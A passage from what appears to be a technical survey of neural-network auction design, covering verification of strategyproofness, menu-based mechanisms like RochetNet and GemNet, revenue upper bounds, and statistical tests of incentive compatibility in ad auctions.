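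The revenue guarantee for repaired one-bidder auctions requires an upper bound on regret, which a certifier provides and a search doesn't. For the second row of the table, the guaranteed revenue is about 0.48 if the sample averages are accurate. That is less than the 0.544 from selling both items together.

Each certificate covers one bidder at one valuation profile, with her true values and the other bids fixed, so the averages in the table still depend on which profiles were sampled. Regret in the 2×2 setting could be as high as 2, so with 1,000 profiles Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.096 at 99 per cent confidence. With that margin, a certified average of 0.014 shows only that expected regret is below about 0.11. The certificates remove the risk that a search missed the best lie at a sampled profile, but the sample may still have missed the profiles with the highest regret.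 Curry and colleagues found a few profiles with regret of around 0.1, many times the average.

Testing many profiles takes a long time. With two bidders and three items, a certificate took 161 seconds on average on a desktop computer. At that rate, certifying both bidders at 10,000 profiles would take about 37 days. Adding an item usually increases the time more than adding a bidder, because the program varies only one bidder's bids and each item adds another bid to vary. With three bidders and two items, a certificate took only 5 seconds. But with three bidders and three items it took 72 seconds, less than half as long as with two bidders and three items, so the time also depends on the particular network.

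### Checking every bid profile for one item

In principle, a single program could cover all profiles by also treating the true values as variables. It would need two copies of the network, one for the truthful report and one for the lie. It would also have to multiply unknown values by unknown allocations, which makes it non-convex.

Auctions that sell a single item without lotteries avoid this problem. *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks* (2025) restates Myerson's result that such an auction has truthful prices exactly when a winner who raises her bid still wins. The program therefore only has to check this monotonicity, which doesn't involve payments or true values.

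*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) uses this to design auctions for bidders whose values are correlated. Even approximating the best deterministic auction for three or more such bidders is NP-hard. The paper starts from a greedy rule that gives the item to the bidder with the highest marginal profit. Let R(x) be the most the seller can expect to earn from a bidder if he charges her x or more, given the other bids, and let f(x) be the density of her value. Her marginal profit is −R′(x)/f(x). If her value is uniform on [0,1], this is 2x − 1 for x above one half and zero below.

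When values are correlated, a bidder who raises her bid also changes what the seller believes about her rivals' values. A rival's marginal profit may then rise above hers, so she can lose the item by bidding more. In that case the greedy rule is not strategyproof, but its revenue is still an upper bound on the revenue of any deterministic strategyproof auction in which truthful bidders never lose money.

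Guo and colleagues train a small network to imitate the greedy rule. It has two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and outputs a score for each of the n bidders and one for leaving the item unsold. The highest score wins. To check the network, they solve the following program for every bidder i and every other possible winner j, including "unsold":

maximise b′ᵢ − bᵢ

subject to

- 0 ≤ bᵢ ≤ b′ᵢ ≤ 1, and every other bid between 0 and 1
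- (a₁, …, aₙ₊₁) = network(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ), with aᵢ the highest score
- (a′₁, …, a′ₙ₊₁) = network(b′ᵢ, b₋ᵢ), with a′ⱼ the highest score.

In each program, the solver searches for a bid that wins and a higher bid that loses against the same rivals. The rival bids b₋ᵢ are also variables, so the search covers every combination of them. There are n² programs, which is 4 for two bidders and 25 for five. Each contains two copies of the network, and so at most 80 binary variables for the ReLUs. If every program has a maximum of zero or no solution, the allocation is monotone everywhere. With the right prices, regret is then zero at every profile, whatever distribution the bids come from.

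### Counterexamples and repairs

Suppose that, for some set of rival bids, the network gives a bidder the item only if she bids between 0.4 and 0.5 or above 0.6. If the seller charges winners the lowest winning bid, 0.4, a bidder who values the item at 0.55 loses if she bids truthfully but gains 0.15 if she bids 0.45. The program reports a gap of 0.2, which measures the distance from the lowest winning bid to the highest losing bid, not how much a bidder could gain by lying.

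A failed check also yields the bids that break monotonicity, and Guo and colleagues use such counterexamples in further training. For each one, they add the penalty

1,000 × max(0, qᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ) − qᵢ(b′ᵢ, b₋ᵢ)),

where qᵢ is bidder i's share of the item after applying softmax to the scores. If her share falls from 0.60 to 0.45 as her bid rises, the penalty is 150. RegretNet also trains on violations that a search has found, but here a final run of the verification programs shows whether any remain.

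If training doesn't remove them all, the seller can repair the auction after the bids come in. He fixes the rivals' bids and solves a smaller program for the highest bid with which the tentative winner would lose:

maximise b′ᵢ subject to (a₁, …, aₙ₊₁) = network(b′ᵢ, b₋ᵢ), with aⱼ the highest score,

once for each j other than i. The largest answer becomes her minimum price. In the example it is 0.6, so a bid of 0.45 no longer wins and the item stays unsold. The price depends only on the rivals' bids, and she wins at any bid above it, so she has no reason to lie. The repair never creates a new winner, so it can't sell the item twice. GemNet, a network for several items, adjusts prices for a similar purpose.

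The seller can use her rivals' bids, and again only those, to raise the minimum price further if that increases expected revenue from this bidder. He then charges the highest of the network's original price, the repair price and the revenue-maximising price.

Guo and colleagues tested 65 distributions, most defined by grids of probabilities. With two bidders, a single training run was enough for every distribution except two that they had designed to be difficult. With three to five bidders, at least six runs in ten produced a monotone network without counterexamples or repair. They ran training 100 times on each of the two difficult distributions, and the best auction that needed repair earned 2 to 3 per cent more than the best one that was monotone without help.

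They also built a strategyproof version of RegretNet by verifying its allocation network, discarding its payment network and charging Myerson's prices. The table shows how far each auction's average revenue fell below the greedy upper bound. It covers the randomly generated distributions and, for two bidders, seven hand-made ones.

| Bidders | Network fitted to the greedy rule | Verified RegretNet | Second-price auction with the best minimum price |
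|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.78% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The fitted network gives up very little revenue to be exactly truthful. Its advantage over RegretNet comes partly from having more information, since computing marginal profits requires the full distribution and RegretNet needs only samples. Guo and colleagues also did little tuning of RegretNet and gave both methods the same 20,000 training steps. With four or five bidders, the verified RegretNet earned less than the second-price auction, so an exact guarantee doesn't show that a learned mechanism improves on a simple rule. None of these comparisons includes lotteries, which can earn more when values are correlated.

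Verification was slow even at this scale. The RegretNet version had two hidden layers of 50 units, and checking the ten five-bidder auctions took 21 to 100 minutes. For the smaller fitted networks, a complete trial took a few minutes without repairs and up to six hours when Guo and colleagues had to repair thousands of test auctions to measure revenue.

### Verifying a network fitted to another rule

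Guo and colleagues suggest that mechanisms in general, including ones written as ordinary code, could be checked by fitting a network to them and verifying the network. In their own experiments, however, the greedy rule is not monotone for most of the distributions, yet the networks fitted to it often pass the check. A network with 40 ReLUs is too small to reproduce the fine detail of the rule, where the violations occur.

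Suppose an auction gives the item to the highest bidder, except that any bid between 0.500 and 0.501 loses. A small network trained on samples from this rule would probably learn only "highest bidder wins" and pass the check. That verdict, though correct for the network, would be wrong for the auction. This does no harm if the seller runs the network, as Guo and colleagues intend, but it matters if she runs the original code.

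A guarantee proved for the network extends to the original rule only if someone also bounds the difference in bidders' utilities between the two at all types and reports. A low average error on test samples doesn't establish such a bound. Violations are easier to transfer, because the tester can enter the bids that made the network fail into the original rule. If the rule fails on them too, that proves it is not monotone.

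### What limits the size of the auction

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 current tools performed on standard test problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties it was given for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These properties concern limited changes to particular images.

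The cersyve benchmark is a better comparison for auctions because it requires a property to hold over the entire range of inputs. Three tools solved all 12 of its problems, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A certificate for RegretNet over all profiles in the 2×2 setting would also involve six inputs: four true values and two false bids. The 5×10 setting would involve 60, and even the RegretNet for one bidder and two items has about 21,000 weights. The benchmark results are therefore far from showing that these tools could verify such networks over all profiles.

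Another benchmark tests whether aircraft collision-avoidance networks are monotone. The best tools found violations in all 50 cases. This shows that they can refute monotonicity quickly, but not how well they can prove it.

Better tools could still speed up certificates for single profiles. Curry and colleagues call their solution method "relatively naive", and the leading verifiers now compute bounds on graphics processors and can handle softmax directly. Specialised verifiers have also become easier to write. Vibecheck, which came second, took two months to build with an AI coding agent.

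Attention layers, which RegretFormer and CITransNet use, remain difficult to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 problems about small image networks with such layers. Another tool, ACT, returned "proven" for all 200. That may be correct, but the competition penalises a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the designers had already removed problems where a standard attack had found a counterexample. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

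Selling several items creates a more basic obstacle, because there is no equally simple monotonicity test. A bidder may gain by lying even if raising her bid for an item never lowers her chance of getting it. Suppose a seller offers two items to one bidder, never sells the second, and gives her the first with a probability equal to her bid for the second. The condition holds, because her bid for an item has no effect on her chance of getting that item. A truthful bidder with values 1 and 0 gets nothing, while a truthful bidder with values 0 and 1 gets the first item, which is worthless to her. To stop the first bidder from imitating the second, the seller must charge at least 1 more for the item than for getting nothing. But the second bidder will imitate the first if the item costs any more than getting nothing, so no prices make both bidders truthful.

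Identical items are easier as long as each bidder wants only one, because her type is still a single number. Guo and colleagues verified auctions of two such items, but the program has to cover every pair of winner sets in which a bidder wins at first and loses after raising her bid. With five bidders, that makes 275 cases, compared with 25 for a single item. With ten bidders and three items, there are 59,800.

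### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate usually applies to exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. With rounding, even the order of operations can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and behave differently once deployed. All the verifiers they tested missed this behaviour.

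Rounding probably matters little for an honestly trained auction. Curry and colleagues found that the outputs of their integer program and network differed by about 0.000001, far less than the regrets they certified. In a truthful auction, a bidder on the boundary between winning and losing is also nearly indifferent between the two. The attack by Szász and colleagues matters more when bidders don't trust the seller, who could have a harmless network certified and hide a different rule in the way the network is run.

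The verifier may also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools tested by Ladner and colleagues returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN returned one such answer, and an unfinished tool called Agate returned 955. For now, a bidder has to trust the solver when it reports that no profitable lie exists. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that others can check.

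The program also checks only whether a bidder can gain by lying alone, so its certificate doesn't rule out collusion. In a second-price auction where two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.9, the winner normally pays 0.9. If her rival agrees to bid zero, she pays nothing, and the two can share the savings.

A wrong utility model can cause just as large a failure. Suppose a seller runs a separate second-price auction for each of two items. A program that assumes additive values would certify zero regret, correctly under that assumption. But a bidder may want only one item, value either one at 1, and face a highest rival bid of 0.4 for each. If she bids 1 for both, she wins both, pays 0.8 and gains 0.2, whereas she would gain 0.6 by bidding for only one and paying 0.4.

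## Mechanisms that are truthful by construction

A designer can avoid both misreport searches and certificates by training only within a class of auctions already proved truthful. The proof holds for any weights the network learns and any distribution of values, so training only has to raise revenue. The main risk is that the class leaves out the auctions that earn the most.

### A price list that ignores the bidder's own bid

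Most of these classes rely on menus, which are lists of outcomes with prices. A bidder's menu may depend on the other bids but not on her own. The auction uses her bid to value each outcome and gives her the one with the highest value minus price.

She then does best by reporting her true values. Her report doesn't change the list, and a truthful report gets her the entry that is best for her, so no lie can get her anything better. Including an entry with no items and a price of zero makes the auction individually rational.

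Conversely, every strategyproof auction can be described by menus. With the other bids fixed, a bidder's menu lists every outcome and price she could obtain with some report. Because the auction is strategyproof, a truthful bidder always receives her favourite entry on that menu. A designer who uses menus therefore excludes no strategyproof auction. Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, credit both directions to work by Peter Hammond from 1979.

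The optimal auction for one bidder and two items with values uniform on [0,1] is a menu with four entries. For a bidder who values the items at 0.8 and 0.1, it looks like this:

| Entry | Price | Worth to her | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Item 1 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 0.133 |
| Item 2 | 0.667 | 0.1 | −0.567 |
| Both items | 0.862 | 0.9 | 0.038 |

If she is truthful, she gets item 1 and gains 0.133. If she claims item 1 is worth only 0.6 to her, the auction gives her nothing. If she claims item 2 is worth 0.5, she gets both items but gains only 0.038.

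### Learning the list for one bidder

RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, learns such a menu for a single bidder. Entry k consists of a list αₖ of probabilities, one for each item, and a price βₖ. A truthful bidder's utility is

u(v) = maxₖ (αₖ·v − βₖ).

The bidder's utility from each menu entry is linear in her values v, so her utility u from the best entry is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The slope of u at v is the allocation she receives. The tangent to u at b gives her utility from reporting b, and a convex function never falls below its tangents, so she can't gain by misreporting. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson explain in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) that every strategyproof one-bidder auction corresponds to a convex utility function, and that RochetNet can approximate any such auction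 with enough menu entries. Dütting and colleagues and the team behind MenuNet, a similar network, used duality theory to prove that some of their learned menus are optimal, including several that were previously unknown.

A small change in a price usually leaves the bidder's choice unchanged, so gradient ascent gets little signal. Training therefore uses a softmax that spreads her choice over the best few entries. The finished auction has to use the exact maximum, because with the softmax a truthful bidder would sometimes receive her second-best entry, and she could exaggerate her values to avoid that.

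Menus become much harder to write when a bundle is worth more or less than the sum of its items. Suppose an entry offers each of two items with probability one half. A coin flip could decide whether the bidder gets both items or neither, or it could decide which one of the two the bidder gets. A bidder who values the pair at 1 and a single item at zero would pay up to 0.5 for the first lottery and nothing for the second. Each entry therefore needs a probability for every bundle, and 50 items form about 10¹⁵ bundles.

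*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) represents the lottery in each menu entry by a few weighted starting points. A learned differential equation, shared by all entries, moves each starting point to a list of zeros and ones that identifies a bundle. Training first adjusts the equation until its endpoints are real bundles, then holds it fixed and adjusts the starting points, their weights and the prices. Because each entry has finitely many starting points, the program can compute the entry's exact value to the bidder, so the auction stays exactly truthful.

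On standard test problems with 50 to 150 items, BundleFlow earned 1.11 to 2.23 times as much revenue as other truthful menus. When Wang and colleagues restricted each menu entry to a single bundle, revenue fell by up to 52.7 per cent, to about the level of those other menus. BundleFlow handles only one bidder, so two bidders never compete for the same item.

### One item and several bidders

For a single item, a designer can use Myerson's result that monotone allocations have truthful prices. MyersonNet, also from Dütting and colleagues, converts each bid b into a score with a learned function that never falls as the bid rises. The highest score wins unless it is negative, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. If every bidder's score is 2b − 1, the mechanism is Myerson's optimal auction for values uniform on [0,1]. Bids of 0.8 and 0.6 then score 0.6 and 0.2, so the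 first bidder wins and pays 0.6.

Each score depends on one bid only, which costs revenue when values are correlated. Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Valuation Distributions*, let each score depend on all the bids:

rᵢ(b) = min over z of max over q of ( A_zq·bᵢ − C_zq·b₋ᵢ + D_zq ).

The learned numbers A are always positive and the learned numbers C are never negative, so when a bidder raises her bid, her own score rises and no rival's score does. A winner who raises her bid therefore still wins. The option of not selling also has a score, which no bid can raise. The winner's price is the bid at which her score equals the next highest score, and a formula gives this bid because the scores are piecewise linear.

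In seven tests with two to ten bidders, this network earned 2 to 5 per cent more than MyersonNet. It earned up to 54 per cent more than a second-price auction, with revenue of 0.636 against 0.414. But MyersonNet earned 0.622 in the same test, so most of that gain doesn't require scores that depend on the rivals' bids. Guo and colleagues point out that the second-price auction in these comparisons had no minimum price.

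They also object that the conditions on the scores are stricter than truthfulness requires. Truthfulness requires that a winner who raises her bid still wins, but her score may fall as long as it stays the highest. Guo and colleagues give an example in which no scores that meet the conditions can produce the optimal auction. Huo and colleagues acknowledge a narrower limit, that their network can withhold the item only in one connected region of bids. They expect this to matter only for very abnormal distributions.

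In experiments by Guo and colleagues, networks of this kind earned less than a second-price auction with the best minimum price. Guo and colleagues designed a competing method, which verifies an unconstrained network after training, and they used different distributions from those of Huo and colleagues. Still, their results show that a guarantee by construction can lose more revenue than the auction's extra flexibility gains.

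### Affine maximizers

With several items, one bid per bidder no longer describes a type, and a simple score isn't enough. An affine maximizer auction instead starts from a list of joint outcomes a₁, …, a_K, each of which specifies what every bidder receives. Each bidder i has a positive weight wᵢ, and each outcome has a boost cₖ, which may be negative. The auction chooses the outcome with the highest adjusted welfare,

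Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(aₖ) + cₖ,

where vᵢ(aₖ) is the value that bidder i reports for her part of the outcome. If a\* is the chosen outcome and c\* its boost, she pays

pᵢ = (1/wᵢ) · [ maxₖ( Σ_{ℓ≠i} w_ℓv_ℓ(aₖ) + cₖ ) − ( Σ_{ℓ≠i} w_ℓv_ℓ(a\*) + c\* ) ].

This is the amount by which her presence lowers the adjusted welfare of everyone else. Subtracting it from her value for a\* gives her utility, which is 1/wᵢ times the adjusted welfare of a\* at her true values, minus a term that her report can't change. If she reports truthfully, the auction maximises that adjusted welfare, so lying can't increase her utility.

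The optimal auction that Okada and Mikami found for values uniform on [c, c+1] belongs to this class. All weights are 1, an outcome that splits the items has a boost of −1/3, and "no sale" has a boost of 2c + (√(4c² + 6) − 2c)/3, which is about 20.05 when c = 10. Suppose bidder A values the items at 10.9 and 10.1, and bidder B values them at 10.2 and 10.7.

| Outcome | Adjusted welfare |
|---|---|
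| Both items to A | 21.00 |
| Both items to B | 20.90 |
| Item 1 to A, item 2 to B | 21.27 |
| Item 1 to B, item 2 to A | 19.97 |
| No sale | 20.05 |

The auction splits the items. Without A, the best outcome would be worth 20.90. With A, the adjusted welfare excluding A's value is 10.7 − 1/3, or 10.37, so A pays the difference, 10.53, for item 1. B's bid alone sets A's menu, which also offers item 2 for 11.03 and both items for 20.90.

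Curry and colleagues train the weights, boosts and outcomes, including lotteries, by gradient ascent on the payments. They start with 2,048 or 4,096 random outcomes. In one trained auction, only ten of these won in 100,000 test profiles, which makes the auction much easier to understand than one learned by RegretNet. In 2023, Zhijian Duan and others introduced AMenuNet, which learns such an auction with a transformer, a network built from attention layers.

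Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that affine maximizers are the only strategyproof mechanisms if participants can value joint outcomes in any way. The theorem does not cover the usual auction, where a bidder cares only about her own items and never minds getting more of them. Other truthful auctions exist in that setting, and some may earn more than affine maximizers.

### When two menus promise the same item

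GemNet is not limited to affine maximizers. It learns a separate menu for each bidder, based on her rivals' bids. This makes truthfulness easy to guarantee, but two bidders may choose menu entries that include the same item.

Suppose two bidders compete for a single item, and each may buy it for 0.1 less than the other's bid. If they bid their true values of 0.7 and 0.75, their prices are 0.65 and 0.6, and both want to buy. If the seller tosses a coin to choose between them, the first bidder's expected gain is 0.025. But if she bids 0.9, the second bidder's price rises to 0.8 and he drops out, so she gets the item for certain and gains 0.05. The coin toss makes her outcome depend on whether he wants to buy, which her bid can change.

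Wang and colleagues first penalise such conflicts during training. They accept a network once conflicts fall below 0.1 or 0.5 per cent, depending on the setting, and then change prices to remove the rest. With two bidders, changing one bidder's menu is enough. The procedure fixes the rival's values at a grid point and goes through a grid of the bidder's own possible values. For each of these, it works out what the rival would choose and which of the bidder's entries would clash with that choice. An integer program then finds the smallest price changes that make the bidder prefer an entry without a clash in every case. A solution always exists because the program can make every entry too expensive except the free one that offers nothing. The changes depend only on the rival's bid, so the menu stays truthful. With more bidders, the procedure adjusts the menus one after another.

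Real bids fall between grid points, where the auction uses the price changes from the nearest point. To rule out conflicts there too, the program requires her favourite entry to beat every other by a margin of

s = ε + εL_p + L_a·(m·v_max·ε + mε²/2).

Here ε is the grid spacing, m the number of items and v_max the highest possible value. L_p and L_a are the Lipschitz constants of the menu's prices and probabilities as functions of the rivals' bids. According to the proof, no entry's utility changes by more than s/2 between a grid point and the bids nearest to it, so the favourite entry stays the same. A second margin, for the probabilities, ensures that the chosen lotteries never give out more than one unit of an item. In the experiments, L_a was usually between 0.00001 and 0.0001, so the lotteries on a menu hardly varied with the rivals' bids, and almost all the variation was in the prices.

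The printed margin appears to be too small for additive bidders and three or more items. The proof allows for a change of only ε/2 in an entry's value when the bidder's values change. But if all her values rise by ε/2, a bundle of m items gains mε/2 relative to getting nothing. The ε in the formula is enough for two items but not for three, where the change is 1.5ε. Replacing that ε with mε would fix this but would make the price changes slightly larger. Without the fix, an auction of three or more items could in principle sell the same item twice at a profile between grid points. The seller would be able to see this error, unlike a profitable lie in RegretNet.

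The grid also limits how large an auction the method can handle. For two bidders and two items with 100 levels per value, the plain method would take three years to solve 10,000 integer programs at about 2.7 hours each. Wang and colleagues cut this to about an hour, mainly by skipping grid points without conflicts and keeping choices that already work. The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items.

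### Revenue against regret-trained networks

The table compares average revenue for additive bidders with values uniform on [0,1]. The regret-trained column shows the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer, and the last column gives a gradient-search estimate of how much bidders could gain by misreporting their values to that mechanism.

| Bidders × items | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | Regret-trained network | Its estimated violation |
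|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
| 2×5 | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.31 | 2.437 | 0.0015 |
| 3×3 | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 | 0.0018 |
| 3×5 | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 | 0.0110 |

In the first three settings, GemNet earns 1.5 to 2.6 per cent more than AMenuNet. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the limits of affine maximizers, and their plots do show AMenuNet withholding items where GemNet sells one. But AMenuNet's training may also have missed the best affine maximizer, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the gap is due to those limits.

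The regret-trained networks earn up to 5.5 per cent more than GemNet in these settings, but part of that revenue depends on bidders reporting truthfully even when lying would benefit them. The true violations may also be far larger than those in the last column, as You and colleagues found for RegretFormer.

GemNet's 3×5 result looks too good. A seller with ten items could run this auction twice, with five items each time, and earn about 6.25 from three truthful bidders. That is more than the 6.18 that You and colleagues measured for a RegretFormer with very large violations. GemNet's result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

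### Upper bounds on truthful revenue

None of these comparisons shows how much the best truthful auction could earn. An upper bound on that amount comes from adding up truthfulness constraints with suitable weights. Suppose a seller has one item and one buyer, whose value is 2 or 1 with equal probability. Let the high type receive the item with probability x_H and pay p_H, and the low type with probability x_L and pay p_L. The high type must not gain by imitating the low type, and the low type must not prefer to stay out:

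p_H ≤ 2x_H − 2x_L + p_L

p_L ≤ x_L.

Adding half the first line to the second gives ½p_H + ½p_L ≤ x_H. The left side is expected revenue, and x_H is at most 1, so no truthful auction earns more than 1. A fixed price of 2 earns exactly 1.

Other weights also give valid bounds, as long as the weighted payments add up to expected revenue. Using only the constraints that neither type prefers to stay out, with a weight of one half on each, gives a bound of 1.5. Weights that meet this condition behave like a flow. Each type's inflow is its own probability plus whatever comes from other types, and all of it flows out to types it could imitate or to the option of staying out.

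Jiang and colleagues use a neural network to choose these flows. For each combination of the rivals' values, the network outputs the shares in which each type divides its flow. Solving a system of linear equations then gives flows that balance exactly, apart from rounding error. Even an untrained network therefore produces a valid bound for the grid, and training only tightens it. With two bidders and two items, linear programming became intractable at 12 levels per value, while the network handled 50.

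The grid rounds all values up, so extending the bound to continuous values takes a further step. If values are uniform, flow from each point in a grid cell can go to the points in the same position in other cells. The differences between types are then the same as on the grid, so only the rounding changes, and removing it can only lower the bound. In the 2×2 setting, the bound for continuous values fell from 1.186 with two levels to 0.944 with ten and 0.892 with fifty. In the 1×2 setting, where the optimum is 0.549, a grid with 200 levels gave a bound of 0.552.

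These bounds show that GemNet is close to optimal. According to Jiang and colleagues' figures, it comes within 1.8 per cent of the bound in the 2×2 setting. With three bidders and two items, it earns 1.079, compared with a bound of 1.120.

An auction that earns more than a valid upper bound on truthful revenue cannot be truthful, just as one that earns more than a known optimum cannot. In the 2×2 setting, RegretNet's revenue is 0.030 above GemNet's 0.878 and at least 0.016 above what any truthful auction could earn. The GemNet paper reports GemNet's revenue in this setting as 0.878 in its table but 0.8979 in its text. The figure in the text must be wrong, because it is also more than a truthful auction could earn.

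With three bidders and two items, RegretNet earned 1.111, and the bound doesn't reveal its incentive violation, even though the estimated violation was twice as large as in the 2×2 setting. The method is weaker still for non-uniform values. Jiang and colleagues computed a bound of 0.588 for two bidders, two items and a distribution that favours low values, but it applies only to the rounded values. They describe the correction that would extend it to continuous values as loose on coarse grids.

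Okada and Mikami proved their auction optimal using a hand-derived dual bound that equals the auction's revenue, about 20.786 for c = 10. This setting therefore provides an exact benchmark for learned auctions with two bidders, two items and continuous values.

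## Measuring incentives in auctions that are in use

An advertiser who buys space on web pages never sees the auction's rule. She submits a bid, then learns whether her ad appeared and what she paid. The winners of one company's auction may also go on to compete in a second auction run by the publisher, as Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019) point out in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*. Truthful bidding can then be a mistake in the sequence as a whole, even if each auction is truthful by itself. The advertiser can still test the whole system with her own bids, against real rivals.

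### Changing the bids and comparing the results

In a bid-perturbation test, an advertiser randomly splits many similar auctions into groups. In one group she bids her true value v. In each of the others she bids v times a fixed factor, such as 0.95 or 1.05. She calculates her average utility in each group, which is v times the share of auctions she won, minus her average payment per auction. If a group with scaled bids has higher average utility than the truthful group by more than chance can explain, the auction is not truthful.

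Suppose a bidder's value is 1 and she faces one truthful rival whose value is uniform on [0,1]. In a first-price auction, bidding truthfully earns her nothing. Bidding 0.95 wins 95 per cent of the time and earns her 0.05 per win, or 0.0475 per auction on average, so a few hundred auctions are enough to detect the violation.

Small violations are much harder to detect. A bidder can't enter two bids in the same auction, so she has to compare separate groups of auctions, and her luck differs between them. In the toy auction, where the winner pays 0.98 times the lower bid plus 0.02 times her own, her best lie gains her about 0.0002 per auction. She would need about 17 million auctions in each of two groups for that gain to be twice its standard error.

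Feng and colleagues designed an algorithm that chooses which bids to try when estimating a bidder's ex interim gain, the most she can gain on average from a single lie. In each round, the algorithm bids truthfully in one group of auctions and tries the most promising other bids in the rest, with a bonus for bids it has rarely tried. A second version, for a company that bids for many advertisers without knowing their values, looks for the value at which a bidder would gain most by lying.

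A misreport search on a known network can only underestimate regret, but an estimate from live data can also be too high. Suppose the advertiser with value 1 takes part in 1,024 ordinary second-price auctions, split into eight groups. She bids 1 in one group and slightly less in the other seven. Her true gain from lying is zero, but the best result among the seven groups will beat the truthful group's by about 0.03 on average. Feng and colleagues prove a bound on how far their estimate can fall below the true gain, but not on how far it can rise above it. The advertiser can avoid this error by choosing the best bid from half of her data and measuring its gain on the other half.

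The algorithm also assumes that the competition stays the same throughout the test. Feng and colleagues ran it only on simulated auctions and left real ones to future work.

### A metric from small changes

An advertising platform has an easier task, because it can replay logged auctions with different bids. Deng, Lahaie and colleagues proposed a metric for this purpose in *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) and computed it on data from a major ad exchange and a major search engine. Let x(v) be a truthful bidder's chance of winning, p(v) her average payment and û(v) = v·x(v) − p(v) her utility. As the same researchers restate it in *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (2021), the metric is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of

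( E[û((1 + ε)v)] − E[û((1 − ε)v)] ) / ( 2ε·E[v·x(v)] ).

By Myerson's result, û rises at the rate x(v) in a truthful auction. A bidder's utility is therefore about 2ε·v·x(v) higher when v is raised by a fraction ε than when it is lowered by ε, so the metric is 1. In a first-price auction, û is always zero, so the metric is also zero. Bidders gain by lowering their bids a little if the metric is below 1, and by raising them a little if it is above 1.

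For the toy auction, the first section found û(v) = 0.49v² and x(v) = v. Take a bidder with value 0.8 and ε = 0.1:

- û(0.88) = 0.3795 and û(0.72) = 0.2540, a difference of 0.1254.
- The denominator is 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128.
- The metric is 0.1254/0.128 = 0.98.

The metric measures how quickly a bidder starts to gain as her bids move away from her true values. At 0.98, cutting her bids by the first 1 per cent gains her roughly 0.02 per cent of the value she wins, and further cuts gain less. The metric doesn't show how far her most profitable bids are from her true values or how much she would gain from them.

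Deng and colleagues say the metric is simpler to compute than regret because it doesn't require a search for the best lie. It covers only lies in which the bidder multiplies all her bids by the same factor, close to 1. They argue that advertisers typically bid this way.

The metric also averages over values, so opposite violations can cancel. Suppose a seller gives a single bidder an item whatever she bids, and her value is 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability. For bids near 0.4, the price rises by 0.2 for each unit she adds to her bid, and for bids near 0.8 it falls by 0.1. She gains by bidding below her value when it is 0.4 and above it when it is 0.8, yet the metric is exactly 1.

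A platform that replays its logs usually has to treat the logged bids as true values. If someone with a value of 0.5 could profit by lying, the violation is real even if the advertiser who bid 0.5 had a value of 0.7. But the average gain from lying is then weighted by how often each value was bid instead of how often advertisers held it, so it may be a poor estimate of what the actual advertisers could gain.

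### Minimum prices that depend on past bids

A seller who runs only second-price auctions can still give bidders a reason to lie by using their bids to set later minimum prices. Suppose there is one bidder, whose values are uniform on [0,1]. The first round has no minimum price, and the seller sets the second round's minimum at the price that would have earned the most from the bidder's first-round bids. If she bids truthfully, the minimum is 0.5 and her average utility in the second round is 0.125. If she lowers all her first-round bids by 10 per cent, she loses nothing in that round, the minimum falls to 0.45 and her average second-round utility rises to 0.151. The metric is 1 for either auction alone, but a version that counts the effect on later rounds gives 0.5.

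Lahaie, Munoz Medina and colleagues developed tests for incentive compatibility in *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) and tried them on real auction data. They found that several natural experiments fail.

One mistake is to add a fixed amount to every bid instead of multiplying every bid by the same factor. Suppose a buyer bids 1 in 60 per cent of auctions and 3 in the rest. With no competition, a minimum price of 3 earns the seller 1.2 per auction and a minimum of 1 earns 1, so the seller chooses 3. If the buyer adds 0.5 to every bid, a minimum of 3.5 earns 1.4 and a minimum of 1.5 earns 1.5, so the seller chooses 1.5. Her higher bids have halved the minimum price, and she might wrongly conclude that bidding more is safe. Multiplying every bid by the same factor multiplies the seller's best minimum price by that factor too.

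Random splitting can also fail. A seller may calculate one minimum price from all of a buyer's bids on a website. If the buyer then raises a random half of those bids and lowers the other half, both halves face the same minimum, so comparing them doesn't show whether her bids affect it. She has to group her bids the way the seller does, which she may not know. In *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues add that the test loses power when other business rules also constrain the minimum price. They still found that a buyer could detect, at reasonable cost, that a seller was using her bids to set it.

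### Testing with control of every bid

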